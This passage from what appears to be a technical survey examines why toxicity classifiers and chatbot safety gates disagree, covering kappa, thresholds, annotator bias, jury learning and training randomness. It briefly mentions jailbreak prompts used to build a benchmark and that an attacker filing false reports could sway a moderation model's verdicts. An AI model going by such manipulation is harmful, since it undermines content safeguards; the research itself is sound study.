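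Several moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed worried that panels would delay decisions, and one said that a ruling on a post comes too late to matter if it takes three days. A chatbot user is unlikely to wait even a few minutes, so the gate has to act immediately when the classifiers disagree. The developer can use the reviewers' later verdicts to adjust thresholds or retrain the combiner.

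## How often classifiers disagree

Swapping one classifier for another changes which replies a developer's users see and what results a researcher publishes. How much they change depends on how often the two classifiers give different verdicts on the same text. Counting these disagreements takes no human labels, because the researcher only compares two sets of verdicts. But agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since two classifiers can both miss the same veiled threat.

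### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which two classifiers assign the same label. It is easy to understand, but it is high whenever both classifiers flag few texts. If each flagged a random 2% of texts, they would agree on about 96% of all texts, because both would pass nearly everything.

Kappa corrects for this. The version for two classifiers, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

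where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If one classifier flags a share a of the texts and the other a share b, then

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

A kappa of 1 means the verdicts are identical, and a kappa of 0 means they match no more often than expected by chance. The two random classifiers agree on 96% of texts but have a kappa of 0.

Correlation compares the classifiers' scores before thresholds turn them into verdicts. Pearson's r is 1 if one classifier's scores plotted against the other's form a rising straight line. Spearman's ρ uses only the order of the texts, and is 1 if both classifiers rank them identically. Two classifiers can therefore correlate perfectly and still disagree about which texts to flag. If classifier B always returns exactly half of classifier A's score, both correlations are 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 for each, A flags every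 text it scores at 0.5 or above, while B flags only those that A scores at 1.

### The same ranking with different thresholds

Suppose two classifiers rank 1,000 texts identically. A flags the top 100 and B flags the top 40.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A passes | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 texts, or 94%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.868, so

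κ = (0.94 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) = 0.55.

Spearman's ρ is 1. The classifiers give different verdicts on 60 of the 100 texts that A flags, so they aren't interchangeable, although the raw agreement or the rank correlation alone might suggest they are. All of this disagreement comes from the thresholds. If the developer lowers B's threshold until B flags 100 texts, kappa rises to 1.

Two other classifiers, C and D, might each flag 70 of the 1,000 texts, with 40 in common. They also disagree on 60 texts, so their raw agreement is again 94%, and their kappa is 0.54. But C and D flag the same number of texts, so they disagree because they rank different texts highest. Moving both thresholds together might raise or lower kappa somewhat, but no choice of thresholds would make them rank the texts the same way.

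To separate the two kinds of disagreement, a researcher can adjust the thresholds until both classifiers flag the same share of texts and then recalculate kappa. Any disagreement that remains comes from the ranking. This requires the scores, which many papers don't publish. If a paper reports the share of texts each classifier flags, a reader can at least calculate the highest kappa those shares allow. Two classifiers with the same ranking disagree only on the texts between their thresholds, a share of |a − b|, so the ceiling is

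κ_max = (1 − |a − b| − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A and B reach their maximum possible kappa of 0.55, which shows that the looser classifier flags everything the stricter one does, but their rankings could still differ elsewhere. For any pair, a kappa below the maximum shows that the rankings differ.

### Public classifiers compared with Perspective

*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels of seven public classifiers with Perspective's to find a substitute for it, because Jigsaw could change Perspective's model without notice. The table gives the paper's figures for the share of texts flagged and for kappa. The other two columns follow from the formulas above.

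| Classifier or its training data | Texts flagged | Raw agreement with Perspective | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa toxicity classifier (Jigsaw data) | 41.2% | 83% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| OLID | 75.6% | 75% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Collection of 13 datasets | 17.1% | 54% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| hate_speech18 | 18.6% | 53% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MLMA | 87.8% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Davidson et al. | 37.5% | 53% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
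| Founta et al. | 6.0% | 46% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Perspective flagged 55.7% of the texts. The RoBERTa classifier agreed with it most closely, with a kappa of 0.66. Most of their disagreements were over texts that Perspective flagged and the RoBERTa classifier passed. These made up about 16% of the collection, while the reverse case made up about 1%. Different thresholds could account for most of this imbalance. A lower threshold for the RoBERTa classifier might have brought the two closer, if the texts just below its threshold were the ones Perspective flagged.

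The classifier trained on the Davidson data flagged nearly as many texts as the RoBERTa classifier, enough to allow a kappa of up to 0.65. Its actual kappa with Perspective was 0.09, so the two flagged largely different texts. The last classifier in the table is harder to interpret because it flagged so few texts that even a ranking identical to Perspective's would have given a kappa of only 0.10.

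Suau and colleagues chose the RoBERTa classifier for their experiments and describe a kappa of 0.66 as substantial agreement. They don't specify the texts or thresholds in their appendix on the comparison, so another team would struggle to repeat it. Perspective flagged a high share of the texts, which suggests that the collection contained far more toxic language than ordinary chatbot traffic.

Agreement looks better when classifiers' scores are compared. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make small language models less toxic by changing their internal activity. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into features people can often interpret. Detoxify was the main evaluator. As a check, the researchers ran Perspective on Gemma-2-2B's outputs in one configuration, with a single toxicity-related feature switched off. The Pearson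 and Spearman correlations between the two classifiers' scores were both 0.91.

Two classifiers whose scores correlate this highly can still disagree on many texts. Suppose their rankings are related like those of two bell-curve measurements with a rank correlation of 0.91, and each classifier flags its top 5% of texts. They would agree on about 97% of texts, with a kappa of about 0.66, but each would pass a third of the texts that the other flagged. If each flagged its top half, raw agreement would fall to 87% and kappa would rise to 0.74. A correlation of 0.91 in one paper is therefore consistent with a kappa of 0.66 in another.

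Goyal and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the choice of classifier. One configuration is weak evidence for that, because the two classifiers could still disagree on outputs from the study's other methods. They also prefer average scores to the share of outputs above 0.5, because the right threshold depends on the audience and the use. An average avoids the threshold but still depends on each classifier's scale. If one classifier's scores are always half of another's, its average will also be half.

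### Nine classifiers on three million comments

The largest comparison of classifier verdicts is in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023). A noise audit gives the same cases to several decision-makers and measures how much their decisions vary. This one ran nine classifiers on three million YouTube comments on news videos, a million each from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Eight of the classifiers were copies of the language model BERT-large, each trained on a different public dataset of offensive speech, and the ninth was Detoxify.

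The team measured agreement among all nine classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two sets of labels. Its p_o is the average share of classifier pairs that agree about a text. Fleiss' kappa was 0.27 on comments from CNN, 0.25 on Fox News and 0.22 on MSNBC. Only a few individual pairs had a Cohen's kappa between 0.41 and 0.60, and several showed little or no agreement beyond chance.

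The counts of flags are easier to relate to what a user would experience:

- No classifier flagged nearly half of the comments.
- Exactly one classifier flagged about 17.5% of them.
- Four or five of the nine flagged 10.1%.
- All nine flagged 0.03%, or about 900 of the three million.

A comment that only one of the nine classifiers flags would stay up on any site using one of the other eight. Blocking every comment that at least one classifier flags would remove more than half of the discussion, while blocking only the comments that all nine flag would remove almost nothing.

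These counts also show that raw agreement can be high when kappa is low. Nine classifiers form 36 pairs. If one classifier flags a comment and eight pass it, 28 pairs agree, or 78%. If the split is four to five, 16 pairs agree, or 44%. Averaged over all the comments, raw agreement is roughly 80%, while Fleiss' kappa is about 0.25. Most of that 80% comes from comments that all or nearly all of the classifiers passed.

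The audit compares verdicts without adjusting the classifiers to flag the same share of comments, so its results don't show how much of the disagreement better-matched thresholds would remove. Its design also makes disagreement more likely, because eight of the nine classifiers were trained on different datasets with different labelling rules. The results are therefore a good guide to what happens when developers pick public datasets more or less arbitrarily, but are less useful for estimating how much two carefully tuned commercial products differ.

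### Seven systems on the same hateful sentences

Commercial systems also disagree. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven: Perspective, the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). It used 958,500 hateful sentences built from templates. Each sentence begins with "All" or "Some", names one of 125 groups and adds a hostile phrase, usually followed by a call to act against the group. Every group appears with the same phrases, so a difference between two groups' scores can't come from the rest of the sentence.

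The average score on these sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Mistral Large 0.797, with the other three systems in between. The gap between systems also depended on the group targeted. Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's 0.417 for sentences about "woke people", compared with 0.970 and 0.814 for sentences about Christians. The seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

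Two classifiers can give a sentence different scores and still agree on whether to flag it. From the scores and the yes-or-no labels, Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's endpoint flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. OpenAI's lower cutoff partly offsets the gap between the two scales. A developer who ignored the built-in labels and applied a threshold of 0.7 to both systems would see more disagreement than the two companies' own settings produce.

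The general-purpose models had no single cutoff. Fasching and Lelkes asked each model for a score and a verdict, then estimated the score at which the verdict changed. For Mistral Large, this score was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians and above 0.6 for sentences containing slurs against Black people. The Mistral Large estimates are less certain because the model often refused to score sentences containing slurs. Claude and GPT-4o labelled nearly all sentences with certain slurs as hate speech, whatever score they gave. Matching the overall thresholds of two such models would therefore still leave disagreements caused by their different thresholds for particular groups.

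The clearest evidence that the classifiers rank text differently comes from another set of sentences, which praise a group. Mistral's endpoint gave praise of Ku Klux Klan members an average score above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences about "woke people". OpenAI's endpoint gave the same praise 0.03, far below its 0.417 for the hateful sentences. Because the two systems rank the two kinds of sentence in opposite orders on average, no choice of thresholds could make them agree about both. Readers might reasonably disagree too, since praise of the Klan contains no insult but may still offend.

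Fasching and Lelkes don't report how often pairs of systems reached the same verdict, so readers can't compare their results with a kappa from another paper. Their template sentences are also cruder and more uniform than most chatbot output. The four general-purpose models they tested are about two years old, and newer ones may score the sentences differently.

### HateBench and its replication

Machine-written text is closer to what a gate has to screen. For *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had six language models write about 34 identity groups, with and without prompts designed to bypass the models' safety training. Removing refusals left 7,838 texts. Three of the researchers labelled 3,641 of them (46%) as hateful, with high agreement. The team then ran eight detectors on the texts, including Perspective, two versions of Detoxify and an older OpenAI moderation model.

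The detectors' F1 ranged from 0.730 for Detoxify's "unbiased" version to 0.864 for TweetHate, a classifier trained on tweets. OpenAI's model came second with 0.852. The top two may still disagree often, because they can misclassify different texts. Based on their published precision and recall (TPR), they would agree on 72% of the texts (kappa 0.44) if their errors never coincided, and on 91% (kappa 0.81) if their errors overlapped as much as possible. F1 scores alone therefore can't show whether replacing one detector with the other would change many verdicts.

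The comparison also depends on which model wrote the texts. On text from GPT-3.5, OpenAI's detector had an F1 of 0.905 and TweetHate 0.840. On text from GPT-4, TweetHate scored much higher, with 0.824 against 0.658 for OpenAI's detector. The two detectors' performance doesn't change by the same amount when a different model writes the text.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study. The original paper didn't state its thresholds, so they contacted the original team and worked the thresholds out from the published scores and verdicts. They ran nine detectors on the same texts, using the threshold that gave each the highest F1, and compared the results with the original study's. The new threshold was much lower than the original for BERT-HateXplain and much higher for OpenAI's older model.

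| Detector | Original precision / recall | Replication precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 77.4% / 86.7% | 77.0% / 87.3% |
| LFTW | 79.3% / 84.5% | 79.3% / 84.5% |
| TweetHate | 89.2% / 80.8% | 86.5% / 82.5% |
| HSBERT | 71.5% / 89.5% | 70.5% / 90.7% |
| Detoxify, original | 72.4% / 85.8% | 71.6% / 91.1% |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 69.1% / 76.0% | 72.7% / 91.7% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 70.4% / 81.4% | 67.8% / 77.3% |
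| OpenAI's current model | not tested | 82.3% / 85.4% |

The table omits OpenAI's older model because the replication's precision, recall and accuracy for it are inconsistent with each other. For four of the other detectors, recall rose and precision fell slightly, which a lower threshold could explain. The scores for LFTW, a detector from Meta, didn't change.

Thresholds can't explain all the differences between the two teams' results. BERT-HateXplain lost both precision and recall, which lowers F1, but a threshold chosen for the highest F1 can't give a lower F1 than another threshold on the same scores. Detoxify's unbiased version gained on both measures. It caught about 570 more hateful texts while flagging fewer than 30 more harmless ones, which would be very odd if a lower threshold had only added the next texts in the same ranking. Becker and colleagues credit updates to Detoxify, but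 the two teams may have used different scores, since Detoxify returns several for each text.

The two papers calculate F1 differently. LFTW has the same precision and recall in both, but its F1 is 0.825 in the original and 0.818 in the replication. The original averages the F1 for hateful texts with the F1 for harmless ones, while the replication's figure matches the F1 for hateful texts alone. This difference explains part of the apparent fall in TweetHate's F1 from 0.864 to 0.844, since the original result would have been 0.848 on the replication's measure.

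The replication also shows that some detectors are far more sensitive to the threshold than others. F1 hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds for TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify. It had a distinct peak for Perspective and OpenAI's current model, and fell sharply outside a narrow range for HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain. Two researchers using HSBERT with slightly different thresholds might therefore disagree more than two using different thresholds for TweetHate.

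Becker and colleagues also generated 10,953 new texts with nine language models and had GPT-5-mini label them. On the original texts, GPT-5-mini's labels matched the human ones in 87% of cases where it chose between hateful and harmless, a kappa of about 0.73. On the new texts, OpenAI's current moderation model did best. Becker and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI made both the detector and the model that supplied the labels, so the result may partly measure agreement between two related systems.

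### What would make the figures comparable

These studies used different texts, which alone can change kappa a great deal. Suppose two classifiers each have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, and make their errors independently. The table shows how often they agree when only the share of toxic texts in the sample changes.

| Share of texts that are toxic | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
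| 10% | 88% | 0.46 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 |

Raw agreement rises as toxic texts become rarer, while kappa falls by more than two thirds. When half the texts are toxic, most texts that either classifier flags are toxic, and both classifiers usually catch those. When only 2% are toxic, most flags are false alarms, and the two classifiers seldom flag the same harmless text if their errors are independent. Neither the kappa of 0.66 from Suau and colleagues nor the roughly 0.25 from the noise audit would apply to a chatbot whose replies are rarely toxic.

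Measured disagreement also depends on how researchers pick the texts. For a separate study with human raters, Weerasooriya and colleagues drew equal numbers of comments that most classifiers passed, comments that most flagged, and comments that split them almost evenly. This is an efficient way to study hard cases, but only about a tenth of the comments in the full collection split the classifiers that evenly, so agreement on such a sample is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary comments.

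A useful comparison would run every classifier on the same texts, drawn from the setting where a developer plans to use the classifiers. It would include each classifier's version, its threshold and, if it returns several scores, which one was used. It would also use human labels to estimate the share of texts that are toxic. For each pair of classifiers, the four counts in a two-by-two table (both flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, neither flags) are enough to calculate raw agreement, kappa and the maximum kappa possible given how often each classifier flags.

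Researchers should also avoid relying on verbal labels for kappa. Suau and colleagues call a kappa of 0.66 "substantial", following a common scale, while Weerasooriya and colleagues use that word only for 0.81 and above.

Publishing the score for every text would be better still, because other researchers could then match thresholds and measure ranking disagreement directly. Hartmann and colleagues released their snippets with Perspective's scores, so even after Perspective closes, anyone can run Detoxify or another open classifier on the same snippets and compare the scores.

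## Why classifiers disagree

Thresholds account for part of the disagreement between classifiers, but they can't explain why OpenAI's and Mistral's endpoints ranked praise of the Ku Klux Klan and hateful sentences in opposite orders. Differences in ranking can arise when developers decide what a classifier should detect, when they collect labels from people, and when they train a network on those labels, since training involves random numbers.

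### Different targets

Classifiers could disagree about a text without any of them being wrong if they were built to detect different things, such as toxicity, hate speech, offensive language or policy violations. Calling a referee a worthless idiot is toxic because it is rude, but it isn't hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group defined by something like race or religion. A courteous argument that the followers of one religion should lose the vote is hate speech, even if it contains no rude words. Some readers find a swear word about the weather offensive, though it is neither toxic nor hate speech. A policy violation is whatever the operator's rules forbid, so a text can break one company's policy and comply with another's.

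Some guard models take their definition of toxicity from a policy in the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the prompt therefore chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than model versions. Two products that run the same guard can classify the same text differently because their prompts differ.

Jigsaw defined toxicity inconsistently for Perspective. Its public definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion, but it instructed annotators to accept either property alone. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 20 are rude and 10 are likely to make people leave, with 5 counted in both groups. Under the public definition, 5 comments are toxic, while under the annotators' definition, 25 are. A researcher who relied on the public definition would have misunderstood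 what the score measured.

The mismatch grows when researchers use a toxicity score to measure something else. In Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, the maximum F1 for incivility in congressional tweets was 0.33. Perspective did better when human raters used its own public definition. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), crowdworkers applied that definition to randomly selected tweets. After the researchers tuned the threshold on some of the labels, F1 on the remaining tweets was 0.63.

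The definition may not explain the whole gap, because F1 also depends on prevalence. A classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% has an F1 of 0.65 if 30% of the texts are toxic and 0.34 if 5% are. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) avoids this problem by comparing Perspective's scores with human civility ratings. The correlation was 0.51 for short segments of news programmes and 0.29 for whole transcripts. Perspective gave some uncivil segments low scores, and for two shows it predicted far more incivility than people perceived. Speech on television also differs from the written comments Perspective was trained on, so the definition is only part of the explanation here too.

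Researchers often treat toxicity and incivility as equivalent, even though they are different concepts. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) counts a post by a US legislator as uncivil if Detoxify scores it above 0.82, a cutoff chosen with the help of manual labels. By this measure, 0.8% of the Twitter posts were uncivil. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) instead uses GPT-4.1 with a written scale from 0 to 3 that covers attacks on an opponent's legitimacy as well as insults and swearing. A calmly worded tweet calling an elected opponent illegitimate could count as uncivil in the second study but not in the first.

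### Who labels the training texts

Even with a shared definition, people disagree about which texts fit it, and their disagreements follow a pattern. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people but contained no swearing. Another five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swear words but attacked nobody. The other five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

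The table gives the correlations between the raters' attitudes and their ratings. A dash means that the team reported no significant association.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | Posts with swearing, rated offensive | African American English, rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | – | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | 0.25 | – |
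| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.17 | 0.08 (borderline) |

The raters' scores for racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). The correlations for African American English are very small. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, some of which also contained swearing or slurs, conservative raters found the dialect posts more offensive and more racist.

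Conservative raters found anti-Black posts less offensive than liberal raters did, and posts with swearing more offensive. Two classifiers trained on labels from these two groups could therefore rank the posts differently, and moving a threshold would not reconcile the rankings. The raters' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 on a five-point scale, and white raters gave them 3.59. The two groups did not differ significantly on the posts in African American English.

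Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings from the second study. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations are weak, the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, and the team calls the comparison a pilot. It is better evidence that Perspective's scores matched neither group's ratings well than that they matched one group's more closely.

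### What a majority label discards

Developers usually ask several people to label each text and keep the majority's answer. If ten people rate a comment about a religious minority and six call it harmless, the training label is "harmless", just as if all ten had agreed. The label omits the view of the other four, even if they are the only raters who belong to that minority, and training pushes the classifier towards a toxicity score near 0.

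A classifier trained on majority labels can look excellent because researchers also test it against majority labels. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) cite a toxicity task in which accounting for the minority's labels lowered a classifier's AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. AUC is the share of random pairs, one toxic text and one harmless, in which the classifier scores the toxic text higher, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

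Jury learning keeps the individual labels. It trains a network to predict how a particular annotator would rate a text, given the annotator's identity and group memberships. The developer then specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, with a chosen number of seats for each racial group. For each new text, the system randomly picks annotators who fit the specification, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and uses the median of their averages.

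Jury learning predicted individual annotators' ratings with an average error of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. The standard classifier's error was largest for Black annotators, at 1.12, and jury learning reduced it to 0.65. A version given only the annotators' groups had an overall error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. This fits the finding in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* that a threshold for each reader helps far more than one for each demographic group.

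Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts. The comments whose verdicts changed tended to be more divisive. Random pairs of annotators disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

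The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury. The jury model predicted the original annotators' average rating better than the standard classifier did, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Some verdicts may therefore have changed because the jury model was more accurate, and would have changed even with the original mix of annotators. Isolating the jury's effect would require comparing two juries within the same model.

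Jury learning also leaves the hardest choice, who sits on the jury, to the developer, who could fill it with racists or leave out the people a comment attacks. Gordon and colleagues accept this and defend the method as a fairer procedure that doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. They want organisations to publish the composition of their juries so that others can challenge it. Even with a well-chosen jury, the model only predicts how people who never saw the comment would judge it. Those predictions require personal details about annotators, and collecting them puts the annotators' privacy at risk.

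Prompting a language model to answer as different kinds of people would be cheaper, but the simulated people may not resemble real ones. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) surveyed 293 people at a university about 20 posts, half of which the source dataset labelled as hate speech, and sorted the participants into the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. ENFP and ESFP participants were among the readiest to call a post hate speech, with averages above 60%. When the team gave a small Qwen model these two personalities, its verdicts differed on 63% of tweets. As an ESFP, the model favoured calling every tweet hate speech, so nearly all of the disagreement came from tweets it judged not hateful as an ENFP.

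Nationality works somewhat better as a cue. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used 1,580 posts that annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, South Africa and Singapore had labelled separately. Telling the open model FlanT5-XXL where a post came from increased its agreement with annotators from all five countries. GPT-3.5 matched annotators from the three Western countries better than those from South Africa and Singapore. Both models also changed their verdicts when the prompt stated what percentage of people had called the post hateful. If a site passed such figures to the model, an attacker could influence its verdicts by filing false reports. Both models are old, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

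### Identity terms and dialects

In 2018, Jigsaw's researchers found that its Perspective classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". A classifier can learn this error from its training data without anyone intending it. If 60% of the training comments that contain a word are toxic, compared with 10% of all training comments, the classifier reduces its training loss by raising the score whenever the word appears. Jigsaw published its findings and ran a public competition to reduce the problem.

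*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries based on four datasets. The services often relied on terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too many harmless texts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and missed too much hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

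When harmless texts about one group score higher than other harmless texts, a single threshold gives the groups different false positive rates. The obvious remedy is a higher threshold for texts about that group, but whether it works depends on how toxic texts about the group score. In the table, scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary harmless texts average 0 and ordinary toxic ones average 3.

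| Texts | Threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity term | 2 | 2% | 84% |
| Term raises all scores by 1 | 2 | 16% | 98% |
| Term raises all scores by 1 | 3 | 2% | 84% |
| Term raises only harmless scores by 1 | 2 | 16% | 84% |
| Term raises only harmless scores by 1 | 3 | 2% | 50% |

If a group's name raises the toxicity scores of all texts that contain it equally, a separate threshold for those texts gives them the same error rates as other texts. If the name raises only the scores of harmless texts, the same threshold protects harmless speech about the group but lets through half of the abuse against it. The developer then has to improve how the classifier ranks harmless and abusive texts, for example by adding harmless texts that name the group to the training data.

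Separate thresholds are easiest to justify when only the scale differs, as it may with Perspective's inflated scores for German. Software can also identify a text's language fairly reliably, but dialect is harder to identify. Sap and colleagues selected posts in African American English with an automatic detector whose results correlated at only 0.60 with those of detectors that also use information about race. A gate that relied on such a detector would apply the wrong threshold to many people, and one that used the author's race would need sensitive personal data.

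Equal FPRs can also conflict with the least-cost rule. Suppose the scores are calibrated within each group, but one group attracts more abuse. More of the harmless texts about that group will probably have borderline scores, so a common threshold will give it a higher FPR even though the probabilities are accurate. Equalising the FPRs then means accepting a different ratio of misses to false alarms for that group. An operator may have good reasons to do this, but the choice depends on how much each error matters, which the classifier's scores don't determine.

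Supporters and opponents of separate thresholds for different groups can both appeal to non-discrimination. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) call an algorithm discriminatory if it restricts one group's speech more than another's, which a common threshold can do. They also object to applying different approaches to different groups, as separate thresholds would.

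### Chance in training

Gomez and colleagues mainly studied disagreement caused by randomness in training, rather than by definitions, labels or groups. They trained a RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier 40 times on the same dataset, ToxiGen, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the network's final layer and the order of the training texts. They discarded five copies that were less accurate than a published reference model and compared the other 35. They repeated the experiment with a second classifier, trained on Jigsaw's data, and kept 16 of 20 copies.

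| | Trained on ToxiGen | Trained on Jigsaw data |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two copies disagree | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two copies | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The 34.2% figure counts every text on which at least one of the 35 copies dissents, so it can only grow as researchers add copies. It is not the chance that retraining would change a verdict. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of flagging a text, 35 copies would not all agree 83% of the time, but two copies would disagree only 9.5% of the time. The 8.3% is the more useful figure for a developer who trains a classifier once and wants to know how many verdicts depended on luck.

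On a typical contested text, 86% of the ToxiGen copies gave one verdict and 14% the other, a much less even split than the coin flip to which Gomez and colleagues compare these verdicts. The texts were also unusually difficult. Researchers had built some of the datasets to challenge classifiers, and the reference model was 83% accurate on ToxiGen but only 58% to 68% accurate on the other three. Ordinary chatbot replies would probably produce less disagreement.

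Still, a random seed is no reason to block a reply, and its effect varied with the group being attacked. The ToxiGen copies disagreed on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men. For the copies trained on Jigsaw's data, the disagreement rate for racist texts was more than twice the rate for texts attacking women or men.

A majority vote among retrained copies removes much of this randomness. If each copy has a 14% chance of flagging a text, independently of the others, two copies disagree about it 24% of the time, while the majority votes of two five-copy panels disagree only 4% of the time. Voting helps less when the copies split almost evenly.

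### Missing context and implied meaning

People who write about abuse often quote it, so a post condemning a slur can contain the same word as the original attack. A friendly message can contain it too, when members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves. Hartmann and colleagues list both kinds of text among Perspective's false alarms. Perspective received no information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, so it gave the same words the same score wherever they appeared.

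Human raters face the same difficulty when they see only the text. In the second study by Sap and colleagues, conservative raters gave markedly higher racism ratings to posts in African American English that contained a reclaimed slur. The team left out anti-Black posts in the dialect because self-mockery, sarcasm and reclaimed slurs made them too complex to interpret.

For a chatbot, the missing context is often the user's prompt. A classifier that receives only the reply "Yes, all of them" can disagree with one that also receives the question before it, even if their developers used the same definition of toxicity and the same annotators. Giving the first classifier the prompt might end the disagreement.

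Coded language is harder to fix because the missing information is knowledge about the world. A reader who doesn't know that a number or an emoji stands for a hateful slogan will let it through, and so will a classifier whose training data predates that use. Gomez and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that chance may also matter more when toxicity is implicit. Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen both consist mostly of implicit texts, but while the copies disagreed often on Social Bias Frames, both sets of copies disagreed least on ToxiGen.

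### Mistakes and disputes

Hartmann and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between classifiers should stay visible. They want a toxicity score to show how much people agree about a text, and developers to document systematic disagreement between groups of annotators rather than average it away. A developer who treats disagreement between classifiers as error can try to remove it with better data, more context or a vote.

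Gomez and colleagues found some evidence for both views by comparing their retrained copies on texts that several people had labelled. The copies disagreed more often about texts that the annotators had disagreed about, although their training data contained no record of how annotators had voted on each text. A verdict on such a text still doesn't represent anyone's opinion if it depends on the random seed. The copies also disagreed about texts on which the annotators had been unanimous, where a dispute about values is an unlikely explanation.

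How much of the disagreement among annotators is error depends on the question they answered. If a company's policy allows swearing, an annotator who flags a harmless swear word has misapplied the policy, and clearer instructions or training may help. But Sap and colleagues cite datasets whose labels were biased against African American English even though the annotators worked from detailed definitions. If the question is whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, two annotators who disagree may each be correctly reporting their own reaction.

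Recording annotators' disagreement doesn't settle whose view should prevail, and the gate must still release or block each reply. The raters who saw the least racism in anti-Black posts tended to hold the most racist beliefs, and few developers would want to give their opinions equal weight just because they are sincere. If the gate relies on majority labels, the view that prevails depends on who happened to be in the annotator pool. If it relies on a jury whose makeup is published, users can at least see whose views count and object to the choice.

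When two classifiers disagree, a developer can first rule out simpler causes by checking that both have the same definition, giving both the full conversation, and retraining them with several seeds where the weights and data are available. If the classifiers still disagree, the developer can ask a varied group of people to label the texts and record each person's answers. If those people agree, at least one classifier is wrong. If their answers differ according to their beliefs or experience, more accurate training can't produce a verdict that satisfies everyone, and the operator has to decide whose judgement the gate should follow.

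## How these choices change the measured toxicity of a model

A team measuring a model's toxicity must choose a classifier and a threshold, as the developer of a safety gate does. The team must also reduce thousands of scores to a single figure, and some common methods make a small classifier error look like a large fault in the model.

Most published figures follow the procedure in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). *RealToxicityPrompts* took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model then continued the first half, called the prompt, 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective scored every continuation. The paper used the customary threshold of 0.5 for both prompts and continuations, and reported results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately.

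### Four summaries of the same scores

Let s_ij be the score of continuation j of prompt i, with N prompts and k continuations of each. Gehman and colleagues introduced two metrics. Expected maximum toxicity takes the worst score for each prompt and averages it over the prompts:

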